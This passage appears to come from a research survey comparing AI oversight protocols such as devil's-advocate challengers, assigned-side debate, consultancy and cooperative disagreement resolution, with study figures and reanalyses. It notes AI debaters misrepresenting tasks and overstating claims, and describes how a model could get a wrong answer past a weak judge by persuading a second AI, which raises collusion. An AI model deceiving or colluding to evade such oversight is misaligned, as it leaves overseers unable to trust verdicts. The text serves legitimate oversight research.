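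An earlier paper, *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), also found that counterarguments increased satisfaction without significantly changing how safe people felt. Its figures for juniors match those of the 12 counterargument groups in the 2026 paper, so the two papers probably describe the same participants and should not count as separate evidence.

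The tasks had no right answer, so neither paper can show whether the AI improved decisions. About 80% of decisions matched what the seniors wanted. Satisfaction is also a poor substitute for accuracy. In the experiment on reoffending, participants with the interactive challenger to RiskComp made the most accurate decisions, but they rated their own performance lowest and found their teammates' information less useful than groups without a challenger did.

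### A challenger for a panel that oversees an AI

When a panel of people approves or rejects an AI's answers, the AI that argues against each answer could be the same model or a different one. None of these experiments compared these two options. RiskComp and GPT-3.5 were entirely different systems, and the hiring facilitator was not challenging another AI's advice.

A different model seems the better choice for the challenger, because a copy of the adviser is likely to miss the same mistakes. But using a different model is not enough, since GPT-3.5 gave no reliable help on the defendants that RiskComp handled worst, even though it did not share RiskComp's training data. The panel should probably also tell the challenger what it knows about the adviser's weaknesses, such as gaps in its training data and the kinds of question it has got wrong.

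A challenger that always objects will often be wrong, so it involves the same trade-off as a mistaken dissenter, which can be put as a general rule. Suppose the panel would otherwise accept every answer. Let *a* be the share of answers that are right. The challenger leads the panel to reject a share *r* of the wrong answers and a share *s* of the right ones. The panel makes fewer mistakes overall only if

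(1 − *a*) × *r* > *a* × *s*

RiskComp was right in about 56% of the cases in the experiment. At that accuracy, the challenger helps if the panel is at least 1.3 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. If the adviser is right 95% of the time, the ratio must be more than 19. A panel may accept a lower ratio if approving a wrong answer does much more damage than rejecting a right one. Even so, the conditions behind the reoffending results were unusually favourable to constant objection.

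In that experiment, mistaken challenges did not make groups significantly less likely to follow RiskComp when it was right. With a better adviser, the greater danger may be that people start ignoring the challenges. If 19 out of 20 objections are mistaken, the panel will probably learn to skip them and miss the correct one. One of Lee's seniors found the AI's counterarguments useful at first but increasingly ignored them, even though the discussion lasted only 20 minutes. Objecting only when the panel agrees quickly, as the hiring facilitator did, would reduce the number of mistaken objections. But a panel with a good adviser will often agree quickly because the answer is right, so some objections would still be mistaken.

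People can also become too confident in an answer that survives a weak challenge. In *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, Han and Martelaro (2026) asked 45 design students, each working alone, to redesign a city website where residents report problems such as potholes. One third reviewed their own proposals without guidance, one third followed written instructions for thinking about conflicts between the site's users, and one third received objections from an AI.

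The students who received the AI's objections revised or extended 1.9 of their ideas on average, compared with 0.5 for those who had no guidance. Students with written instructions changed 1.6, which was not significantly different from the AI group, so a good checklist may provide much of the same benefit. The study did not measure whether the designs were better. Several students in the AI group said they felt more confident because the AI had "tested" their ideas, although it had only imagined what residents and city staff might say. Han and Martelaro warn that people may treat this imagined feedback as a substitute for asking real users. A panel could make a similar mistake by approving an AI's answer because the challenger found no flaw, when there was one the challenger was unable to find.

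## Do judges get more answers right when two AIs argue assigned sides?

When a challenger objects to an AI's answer, a panel hears the case against it. In a debate with assigned sides, the judge also hears the case for the answer.

Judges have usually answered more accurately after a debate between two AIs than after hearing one AI defend an answer assigned at random. They have not reliably done better than judges who answered on their own, unless the debaters had information that the judge lacked.

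### Debates about a story the judge could skim

The early experiments used people in place of AIs. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), hired writers read science fiction stories of about 5,000 words and argued for one of two answers to a question about the plot. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with up to three short passages from the story. Online workers then had 90 seconds to look at the story, the passages and the arguments before choosing an answer.

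These judges did best when they saw the passages without the arguments. In a later survey, a quarter of them said they mistrusted the arguments, which is reasonable when half the arguments defend a wrong answer.

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments, because the writers in the earlier experiment had not replied to each other, and gave judges up to five minutes. Judges who saw only the story and passages were right 74.8% of the time. Those who also read both rounds of argument were right 72.2% of the time, a difference that could easily be chance. The arguments also made no difference when judges were paid in a way that encouraged them to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure.

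### Debates about a story the judge could not see

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used the same kind of question but didn't let the judge read the story at all. Most of their debaters were on New York University's debate team. Debaters could quote short excerpts, which the software marked as genuine, and the judge could ask questions and decide when to stop. In the consultancy condition, one person defended a randomly assigned answer and had twice as much space per turn, so the judge could read as much text per round as in a debate.

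Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. Debates also took fewer rounds (2.7 on average, against 4) and revealed less of the story (3.5%, against 5.8%). Debate may have worked better because the opponent has an incentive to quote evidence that a dishonest debater leaves out. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater had not used the evidence well, and in 33% the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after changing their mind.

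The advantage disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Judges were right 78% of the time after debate and 80% after consultancy. GPT-4 often repeated quotes it had already given. It was also a poor liar, and an opponent can't add much if the judge already catches the lies. Judges were right more often when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%).

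Debates between AIs did help judges answer correctly in Khan, Hughes and colleagues' *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). They had GPT-4-Turbo draft each argument 16 times and kept the draft that another model rated most persuasive.

| Arguers and judges, with the story hidden | Judge alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human arguers, human judges (Michael and colleagues) | Not tested | 74% | 84% |
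| GPT-4 arguers, human judges (Michael and colleagues) | Not tested | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo arguers, human judges (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo arguers, AI judges (Khan and colleagues) | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the AIs were. More persuasive consultants made the AI judge less accurate, because they improved more at defending wrong answers than right ones, but more persuasive debaters made it more accurate. This is probably the most encouraging result for debate, since training an AI on a judge's verdicts pushes it to become more persuasive. But developers had already trained these models to be honest, and a model that is better at lying might behave differently.

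Letting human judges ask questions during the debate made no difference to their accuracy, unlike in Irving and Askell's informal trials.

### Why it matters that the story was hidden

A judge who can't see the story starts out close to guessing, so almost any true information will help. The debaters can supply it in a form the judge can trust, because they can leave out quotes but can't forge them. Economic models of disclosure predict that under this condition, rivals will reveal the truth even to a naive judge. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotes, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a version of the story in which that answer was right.

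The baseline had also changed. Parrish and colleagues compared debate with passages shown without arguments, which is a demanding test. Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy and never showed judges the quotes alone. Their success therefore contradicts the earlier failures less directly than it seems to, and some of it may be due to the quotes rather than the arguing.

In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, AI judges who had the full text of the story were right 92.5% of the time, compared with 75.6% after a debate. Debate is therefore useful here only when the judge can't read the story.

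In AI oversight, the judge may have all the text and still not understand it. The engineer with the database program can read every line, so a genuine quote from the program tells the engineer nothing new. The engineer needs an explanation of how the lines work together, and software can't verify an explanation the way it can verify a quote.

### Debates with nothing hidden

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on this second kind of gap in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using nine sets of questions. In three, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges ranged from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

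Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every type of task. When the article was hidden from them, all the judges except Gemma 7B were also more accurate with debate than when answering alone. When nothing was hidden, the benefit over answering alone was small or absent. On the text questions, GPT-3.5 did slightly better with debate (p = 0.037), Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference, and Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse.

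Gemma 7B may have been too weak to follow the arguments, while Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself, may have had little to learn from them. If so, debate would help most when the judge is somewhat weaker than the debaters but can still follow their arguments. Kenton and colleagues suspect that training also contributes to the problem, because developers train models mainly to answer questions directly, which makes weighing a debate a less familiar task.

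### Judges who already have an opinion

Judges often have strong views on real questions, unlike questions about the plot of an obscure science fiction story. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics as judges. The judges assessed claims that experts had checked against scientific articles, such as whether homemade cloth masks block particles less well than surgical ones. In both conditions, GPT-4o argued and cited sources, and judges could ask it questions. Each judge answered before and after seeing the arguments.

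| Share of right answers, before → after | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All judges | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate helped mainstream judges, who already accepted the scientific consensus, about as much as it helped sceptics, raising accuracy by about seven percentage points in both groups. Rahman and colleagues emphasise that debate's lead over consultancy was much larger for mainstream judges (15.2 points) than for sceptics (4.7 points, not significant). The leads differ because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate, and even that contrast may be due to chance (p = 0.13 in a test of whether the effect depended on prior belief).

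Debate had an advantage partly because it seldom led judges to abandon a right answer. Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies.

### Unfamiliar science, with human and AI judges

The most thorough test of prior beliefs is *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wanted questions on which people have some opinion but little knowledge, so they chose ten scientific and technological developments, including supersonic aircraft, quantum computers and lab-grown embryo models. For each development, they wrote a true and a false general belief, and ten pairs of more specific statements that fit those beliefs.

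For example, the general question might be whether anyone has built an aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. Someone who believes nobody has will tend to accept the false statement that the United States funded research into supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s but gave up because it was not viable. The true statement is that the United States banned such flights, which held back an existing market.

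Participants first chose a general belief, and were classed as "grounded" judges if it was right and "erroneous" judges if it was wrong. When one group was much larger, Carro and colleagues removed some of its members at random. This left the debate condition roughly balanced, with 47 grounded and 45 erroneous judges, but the consultancy condition had 48 and 32. A balanced sample can show whether debate corrects wrong beliefs and whether it damages right ones. Each participant then chose between two specific statements, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 did all the arguing, in three rounds, and had no text hidden from the judges.

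| Human judges | Before | After | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate (92 people) | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 people | 4 people |
| Consultancy (80 people) | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 people | 18 people |

The gain from debate was statistically significant (p = 0.028). Erroneous judges improved most, from 20.0% to 44.4%, while grounded judges went from 61.7% to 70.2%. Neither change was significant on its own. Consultancy did not improve accuracy, but it raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100.

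The evidence that debate improved judges' accuracy is stronger than the evidence that their final accuracy was good. An accuracy of 57.6% is still far from reliable, and with only 92 judges it is hard to distinguish from guessing. The debate group also started ten points below the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. If we compare only the final scores, 53 right out of 92 against 39 out of 80, the difference could easily be due to chance.

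Judges' confidence helped somewhat to identify the better verdicts. When Carro and colleagues combined these judges with others who had read debates, those who were at least 85% confident were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the total. Confidence was more useful when the story was hidden. In experiments by Khan and colleagues, human judges were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and they got 94% of those right.

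AI judges got much less from the same debates. Without any instruction about what to believe, they scored as follows:

| AI judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell after consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%, so the drop was not specific to debate.

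Carro and colleagues think the larger AI models gained little from debate because they already knew most of the facts, so a debate could only repeat what they knew or persuade them to abandon it. To make the AI judges more like people, the team also prompted the models in some versions to hold a right or wrong general belief. This lowered starting accuracy to about 50%. Debate then raised GPT-4o's accuracy by seven points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by ten, but the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 did not change significantly. These results are hard to interpret because the team instructed the models both to keep their assigned view and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept the wrong answer may just have been following the first instruction.

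The results for AI judges matter because training would need far more verdicts than people could give. Carro and colleagues also tested panels of judges who voted or deliberated, but their findings for single judges fit the earlier pattern, in which debate helped people who lacked the facts and had unpredictable effects on AI judges that had the facts or could not follow the argument.

### An adviser who must be wrong half the time

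In nearly all of these experiments, debate looks best when compared with consultancy, partly because the experimenter makes the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time.

Michael and colleagues intended consultancy as a worst case of training on human approval, in which an AI has learned to sound equally convincing whether or not it is right. The even split between right and wrong answers gives judges the same starting odds in consultancy as in debate. But consultancy is a poor model of asking a good AI system for its honest opinion, and Kenton and colleagues concede that it is probably a weak baseline.

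The COVID-19 experiment can show how much the split matters, because Rahman and colleagues report results separately for right and wrong consultants. Adding up their groups, judges with a right consultant went from about 62% correct to 84%, and judges with a wrong one fell from about 61% to 37%. If a consultant is right in a share *p* of cases, and judges respond to it as they did in the experiment, their accuracy will be

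84% × *p* + 37% × (1 − *p*)

If the consultant is right half the time, judges would score about 60%, as they did in the experiment. If it is right about 70% of the time, they would score about 70%, the same as with debate. If it is right 85% of the time, they would score about 77%, which is higher than with debate.

This calculation is biased in favor of consultancy in one respect. When an AI chooses a wrong answer by itself, the question is probably hard, and the judge is less likely to notice the mistake. Kenton and colleagues found that judges did worse against consultants that had chosen the wrong answer than against consultants that were assigned it.

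People's ability to recognise a false argument also offers only limited protection. When a consultant in the COVID-19 experiment contradicted a judge's first answer, the judge switched 75% of the time if the consultant was right and 51% if it was wrong. Even this advantage for the truth may disappear when people are unsure. In the conversations with AI models in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), arguments for true and false answers were equally persuasive to people with low confidence. Arguments for false answers were relatively less persuasive only when people were already confident of the truth.

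### Letting the adviser choose

Open consultancy, in which the AI argues for the answer it prefers, is a fairer comparison. Kenton and colleagues tested it against "open debate", in which one AI defends its preferred answer and an opponent must defend the other. The first AI chose the right answer for 88% of the questions with a hidden article, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of the questions with images.

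Debate no longer had a clear advantage. On questions with a hidden article, judges were more accurate with open consultancy than with debate. On the other questions, the strongest judge did about equally well with both methods, and the weaker judges did better with open consultancy.

But the two protocols produced different mistakes. In a debate, judges were much more likely to notice when the AI had chosen a wrong answer, and also somewhat more likely to reject a right one. A devil's advocate who objects to everything creates the same trade-off. If the AI is right 84% of the time, a small drop in judges' accuracy on its right answers can cancel a large improvement on its wrong ones.

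Overall accuracy may therefore understate debate's value for training, where approving a wrong answer does more harm than failing to reward a right one. For someone who only wants an answer to one question, open consultancy looks at least as good as debate.

An even simpler alternative is for the judge to accept whatever answer the AI prefers, which would match the AI's own accuracy without the judge reading anything. *Confirmation bias* recommends that researchers check whether an oversight protocol does better than this. It also suggests a harder form of open consultancy, proposed by Roger in 2024, in which training rewards the consultant for convincing the judge. An AI trained that way would be better at defending its mistakes, so debate might help the judge more.

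### Showing both arguments to people who expect the AI to be right

A judge who knows the AI's preferred answer may look for reasons to agree with it. *Confirmation bias* describes two experiments on this problem. In the first, 192 people answered questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, and could question an AI model about each one. They knew that the model was usually right, and its preferred answer was correct on three of every four questions.

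Half of the participants first read two arguments by the model, one for each answer. This is close to a one-round debate, except that the judge could then talk to the model. Participants' accuracy rose from about 56% before they consulted the model to about 70% afterwards, but it stayed below the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the model's preferred answer. Final accuracy was 73% for those who had seen both arguments and 69% for those who had not. The researchers had predicted that the arguments would increase the gain in accuracy, but they found no significant evidence of this.

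The arguments did help when the model was wrong (p < 0.001), which matches what Kenton and colleagues found with AI judges. The researchers did not plan this analysis in advance, so it needs repeating. People who read both arguments did not seem to make more mistakes when the model was right, unlike the AI judges in open debate. However, their stated confidence matched their accuracy less well than the other participants' did. The other participants mostly trusted the model, which is fairly well calibrated when the model is right 75% of the time.

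In the second experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each one, they read GPT-4's answer, which was again right 75% of the time, and then researched it online for about 20 minutes. Their research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Half of them also had a list of questions from GPT-4 to guide their research, but it did not help. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without the list. A comparison group of ten people who researched without any AI help also averaged 73%.

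The participants may have treated each true detail they found as support for the whole answer. GPT-4 could translate nine words of a Lojban sentence correctly and still choose the wrong sentence because of the tenth. An opposing argument could point to the tenth word. A checklist can too, but only if one of its items happens to concern the mistake. Experts thought only about 40% of GPT-4's suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

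### Hearing two sides, with or without a fight

None of these comparisons tests whether hostility between the arguers helps. Consultants and debaters both try to persuade the judge, but in a debate the judge hears a case for both answers.

Some results suggest that hearing both cases accounts for most of the benefit of debate. When Kenton and colleagues cut their debates from three rounds to one, the judges' accuracy did not change significantly, even though the two AIs wrote at the same time and so could no longer reply to each other. *Confirmation bias* also cites a 2024 study of trained debaters by Arnesen and colleagues. The strongest baseline they compared with debate was "double consultancy", which is similar to showing the judge an argument for each side.

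AIs at the time may have been too bad at rebuttal for it to matter. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges rated how well debaters engaged with their opponents on a scale from 1 to 5, giving GPT-4 a 1.6 and people a 2.5. In 21% of the human debates that misled the judge, one reason was that a debater didn't respond to the other side. A skilled opponent who exposes a false claim may well help a judge more than a second essay would.

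To test whether hostility itself helps, researchers would need two pairs of AIs, each made up of AIs that already disagree. They would tell one pair to try to win and the other to help the judge, and keep everything else the same.

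## Do AIs told to cooperate inform a judge better than AIs told to win?

Two studies, by Chen and colleagues and by Jiang and colleagues, compared AIs told to cooperate with AIs told to win. Both found that cooperation worked better, but both changed more than the instructions. Much of the improvement Chen and colleagues found also depends on how they scored the judge, and the judge in Jiang and colleagues' study had almost nothing left to decide.

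### Supportive criticism

Chen and colleagues had pairs of language models look for mistakes in answers by another model, GPT-4. The answers came from ReaLMistake, a benchmark of realistic errors that *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (2024) introduced. It has 140 answers for each of three tasks: writing a maths problem that meets a list of requirements, checking claims against evidence, and deciding whether a factual question is answerable. About 62% of the answers contain a mistake.

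The collaborative protocol works as follows:

1. Each model examines the answer alone and decides whether it contains an error. If the two agree, that is the verdict and there is no discussion.
2. If they disagree, each defends its own verdict, but the prompt gives the aim as "collaborative truth-seeking". Each model names two to four checks that would settle the question and applies them to both sides.
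3. Each model quotes the material it relies on. Software marks a quotation as verified only if it matches the text exactly.
4. Each model states the other's strongest correct point, then accepts it or explains where it stops applying.
5. Each model names one way its own argument could fail (the self-audit), and gives a verdict with a confidence between 0 and 1.
6. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides.

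In the database example, the AI defending the program might quote the line that compares email addresses to show that two customers with the same name stay separate. It might then admit that it hasn't checked what happens to customers without an email address. A debater trying to win would have no reason to mention those customers.

The competitive version follows the debates of Kenton and colleagues. In the main experiments, the judge was the same model as one of the arguers, so they did not test a weak judge overseeing stronger AIs.

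Chen and colleagues report that competitive debaters misrepresented what the task required and made claims with far more confidence than the evidence justified, such as calling a maths problem "fundamentally flawed". An independent rater checked claims from the disputed cases. The competitive debates had the largest share of claims that the evidence contradicted, and the collaborative ones had the largest share that it supported, although some collaborative claims were still overconfident.

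Some of this misconduct probably comes from assigning the models positions, regardless of the tone of their instructions. The competitive models debated every answer, even those they had agreed on. In those cases, one model had to defend a verdict it had just rejected, which is hard to do honestly when the mistake is obvious.

### How much depends on the judge

The scores combine two quantities. Precision is the share of flagged answers that really contain a mistake, and recall is the share of mistaken answers that the judge flags. F1 weights them equally, while F2 gives more weight to recall:

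- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
- F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

When GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B argued and GPT-4o-mini also judged, the average F1 was 76.3 for collaboration and 60.1 for competition. Each model working alone scored about 75. When the two models swapped roles and Llama judged, collaboration scored 76.1 and competition 73.4. The gap fell from 16 points to less than three, although the same two models were arguing.

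Changing the judge made less difference in ten repeated runs for which Chen and colleagues report F2 scores. Collaboration led by 21 points with GPT-4o-mini as judge and by 12 with Llama, so the choice of judge accounts for much of the gap but not all of it.

Collaboration depends less on the judge partly because the judge decides fewer cases. The two models initially disagreed on roughly 25% to 40% of the answers, depending on the pair, and only those went to the judge. In the competitive version, the judge decided every case.

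### A judge that flags everything

Suppose a judge doesn't read anything and declares every answer mistaken. Its recall is 1, because it misses nothing, and its precision is the share of answers that contain a mistake, *e*. Its scores are therefore

F1 = 2*e* / (1 + *e*) and F2 = 5*e* / (1 + 4*e*)

The benchmark's error rates give the following comparison, with GPT-4o-mini as the collaborative judge:

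| Task | Mistaken answers | Flag everything (F1, F2) | Collaboration (F1, F2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 62.1% | 76.7, 89.1 | 78.4, 90.1 |
| Fact verification | 62.9% | 77.2, 89.4 | 75.1, 85.5 |
| Answerability | 62.1% | 76.7, 89.1 | 75.4, 83.3 |
| Average | 62.4% | 76.8, 89.2 | 76.3, 86.3 |

Flagging every answer does slightly better on average than collaboration by both measures. Collaboration does better only on the maths problems, where 87 of the 140 answers (62.1%) were mistaken. Its scores there are what flagging every answer would get if 64.4% were mistaken. Both scores fit a judge that flagged 135 answers, including all 87 mistaken ones, and approved only five of the 53 sound ones.

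The results are much the same with other pairs of models. Across the six pairings that Chen and colleagues tested, collaboration's average F1 beat the 76.8 from flagging every answer only once (78.0), and its average F2 never reached the 89.2 from doing so. F2 is an especially poor measure here, because human checkers averaged 89.4, almost the same as flagging everything, even though their F1 was much better, at 92.0. The result is similar for answers by Llama 2, about 80% of which are mistaken. Flagging them all would score an F2 of 95.4, higher than the best collaborative average of 94.3.

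Chen and colleagues revised the paper for the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. The revision includes repeated runs and several ways of using a single model, but no judge that flags everything. Such a judge would be useless in training because it would give an AI the same reward for good and bad answers.

F1, F2 and the number of mistaken answers are together enough to work out how many verdicts were correct. For the maths and answerability tasks combined, the results are:

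| Method | Mistaken answers flagged (of 174) | Sound answers flagged (of 106) | Correct verdicts (of 280) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 174 | 106 | 174 (62%) |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 153 | 83 | 176 (63%) |
| Llama alone | 148 | 77 | 177 (63%) |
| Collaboration, GPT-4o-mini judges | 165 | 90 | 181 (65%) |
| Competition, GPT-4o-mini judges | 88 | 40 | 154 (55%) |
| Collaboration, Llama judges | 161 | 91 | 176 (63%) |
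| Competition, Llama judges | 146 | 76 | 176 (63%) |

With Llama as judge, collaboration and competition were equally accurate. With GPT-4o-mini, collaboration was about ten percentage points more accurate, but it produced only seven more correct verdicts than flagging every answer would have. On fact verification, collaboration produced two more correct verdicts than competition with GPT-4o-mini as judge and five more with Llama. The scores on that task are consistent with 85 mistaken answers, although the stated error rate implies 88.

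Collaboration also did not make GPT-4o-mini better at telling mistaken answers from sound ones. It flagged 95% of the mistaken answers and 85% of the sound ones after collaboration, a difference of 10 points, compared with 51% and 38% after competition, a difference of 13 points. Collaboration mainly made it more willing to flag answers of either kind. This is probably because one model always argues that the answer is sound in a competitive debate, whereas nobody defends an answer that both models flag in the collaborative version. Hearing fewer defences looks like an improvement when most answers are mistaken and the score favours recall.

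### Evidence that flagging can't explain

Some of the other results favour cooperation and don't have this problem. For one pair of models, Chen and colleagues checked whether the arguments about the maths problems identified the mistakes that human annotators had found. The models identified 44% of the mistakes involving a required number format when they collaborated and 38% when they competed. They identified 29% of the cases of missing content when they collaborated and none when they competed. But DeepSeek-R1, the better arguer on this test, found 38% of the format mistakes and 14% of the missing content by itself, and some of these percentages may represent only one or two mistakes.

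Chen and colleagues also measured accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths questions, using two smaller models. With four model calls per question, collaboration was right 90.0% of the time and competition 88.4%. With 16 calls, collaboration was right 90.6% of the time, but competition fell to 56.4%. The stronger model alone was right 90.8% of the time with 16 calls, so collaboration avoided competition's drop in accuracy but did not improve on the stronger model. On a harder set of 30 competition problems, collaboration solved six with 16 calls, the stronger model alone solved four and competition solved one. With four calls, though, competition solved five and collaboration solved three.

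The quotations, stated confidence and self-audit seem to matter little. Removing all three lowered collaboration's average F2 from 86.2 to 85.6, while competition scored 80.2 under the same judge. Skipping debate when the models already agree matters more. Competition improved when Chen and colleagues gave it the same rule, but it still scored lower than collaboration on every pair, even when collaboration had to debate every answer. These comparisons also use F2, so they can't show how much of the remaining difference comes from better judgment and how much from a greater readiness to flag.

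Two copies of GPT-4o-mini gained nothing from cooperating. One copy alone had an average F2 of 82.2, while the pair scored 80.9 when a third copy judged and 74.4 when the weaker Mistral 7B judged. Cooperation therefore seems to need models that make different mistakes and a judge that can follow their arguments.

### Looking for the point in dispute

Jiang and colleagues used harder questions and much weaker judges. The questions came from three expert-level multiple-choice datasets: GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. Two AIs answered each question independently, and the team kept the 620 questions that exactly one AI got right. The two pairs of AIs were GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, got only about a fifth of these questions right on their own.

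In one question, the AIs had to choose the intermediate result in making 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each number once. Claude answered 3/7, because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. GPT-4o answered 6, because 3 + 3 = 6, but had no way of getting from there to 24.

In the debate, GPT-4o had to keep defending 6. Over five rounds it called fractions needlessly complicated and offered 3 × 7 + 3, which uses only three of the numbers. Claude pointed this out, and the judge chose 3/7.

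Disagreement resolution, the cooperative protocol, lets GPT-4o adopt Claude's answer instead. To find the crux of their dispute, both AIs list every specific point they disagree on, such as whether a calculation uses all four numbers, and say who has the stronger argument on each. They also rate their confidence as low, medium or high. The discussion lasts at most five turns.

Since one of the two AIs is always right, a judge who picks between them by flipping a coin will be right half the time. The results below are averages over both judges and all three sets of questions:

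| Method | GPT-4o and Claude | GLM and Kimi | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Two separate consultants | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Always trust the stronger AI | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate by 13 percentage points, but debate did no better than a coin flip. Disagreement resolution also did slightly worse overall than always accepting the answer from the AI that was right more often. An overseer could estimate which AI is more accurate by testing both on questions with known answers.

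Each consultant in the table wrote five rounds of argument without seeing the other's. For GPT-4o and Claude, these separate arguments helped the judge more than letting the AIs talk. On Humanity's Last Exam, Claude started with the right answer 64% of the time, but after the pair talked, the judges were right only about 38% of the time. GPT-4o changed its mind readily in both directions, and Claude sometimes adopted GPT-4o's mistakes. For GLM and Kimi, talking helped a lot.

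Jiang and colleagues also took random samples in which each AI was right about half the time, so trusting the stronger one would no longer help. Cooperation still beat debate in 11 of 12 combinations of judge, pair and question set. Average accuracy across those combinations was about 59% with cooperation and 42% with debate. This is the best evidence for cooperation in either study, because it shows that the AIs often recognised which of them was right. These samples also make the debate result harder to explain, since a judge that flipped a coin would have done better.

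### Agreement leaves little for the judge to decide

Jiang and colleagues express the judge's accuracy under disagreement resolution roughly as

P(both AIs settle on the right answer) + P(they still disagree) × *q*

where *q* is the chance that the judge then picks the right side. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the AIs still disagreed at the end on only 12 of 619 questions. On the other 607, GPT-4o-mini accepted the shared answer 605 times. More than a third of those shared answers were wrong.

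Deferring makes sense for a judge that would get only a fifth of the questions right alone. But when the judge defers, the 62.1% mostly measures how often the two AIs agree on the right answer, rather than how well they inform a judge. In this respect the experiment resembles deliberation, in which the AIs give the answer themselves.

The AIs' stated confidence could not have helped the judge much either, because they were nearly as confident when wrong as when right. Jiang and colleagues scored confidence by squared error, counting high as 75%, medium as 50% and low as 25%. The error was about 0.1 when an AI chose the right answer and 0.5 when it chose the wrong one. An AI that claimed 70% confidence every time would get almost the same scores, 0.09 and 0.49.

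Debate did better with stronger judges. Jiang and colleagues added GPT-4 as a judge for GPT-4o and Claude, and ranked the three judges by how well they did on their own. Cooperation led by 6.3 points with the weakest judge, while debate led by 3.7 and 2.8 points with the other two. A judge that can follow an argument can learn from two AIs that keep disagreeing. The same is true of Llama in the error-detection experiment, which competition hurt far less than it hurt GPT-4o-mini.

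### Tone or freedom to concede

The instruction to cooperate may matter less than permission to change sides. A debater that discovered its mistake could not concede, so the judge got five rounds of increasingly practised argument for a wrong answer. Jiang and colleagues' disagreement resolution also differed from debate in that the AIs had to list their conflicts one by one, and the judge received a message on whether they agreed.

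One of their additional experiments suggests that tone alone has little effect. They didn't change how disagreements were resolved, but they told one AI either to flatter the other and seek agreement, or to disagree plainly and ignore the wish for consensus. On GPQA, accuracy stayed between 66.7% and 68.3% whatever the instruction. The AIs could concede in all of these versions. Nobody tried a debate in which each AI argues to win but may concede, which would be the more useful test for choosing between the two protocols.

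The AIs in both studies were only following instructions, so even the competitive debaters had nothing to gain from deceiving the judge. A model with an incentive to get a wrong answer accepted would face different obstacles in the two protocols. In a debate, its opponent must keep objecting, so the judge always hears the case against that answer. In disagreement resolution, the model only has to convince the other AI, because a weak judge will accept almost anything the two AIs agree on. Jiang and colleagues recommend further work on safeguards against collusion.

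## What happens when AIs discuss until they agree?

When Jiang and colleagues let two AIs change their answers, the two nearly always ended up agreeing, and a weak judge accepted whatever they agreed on. Many researchers leave out the judge and let the AIs decide on the answer themselves.

Suppose three AIs check the engineer's database program. Each reads it alone and states whether it works and why. Each then reads what the other two wrote and answers again. After a fixed number of rounds, the majority verdict becomes the group's answer, though in some versions the AIs must all agree. This kind of deliberation is often called "multi-agent debate".

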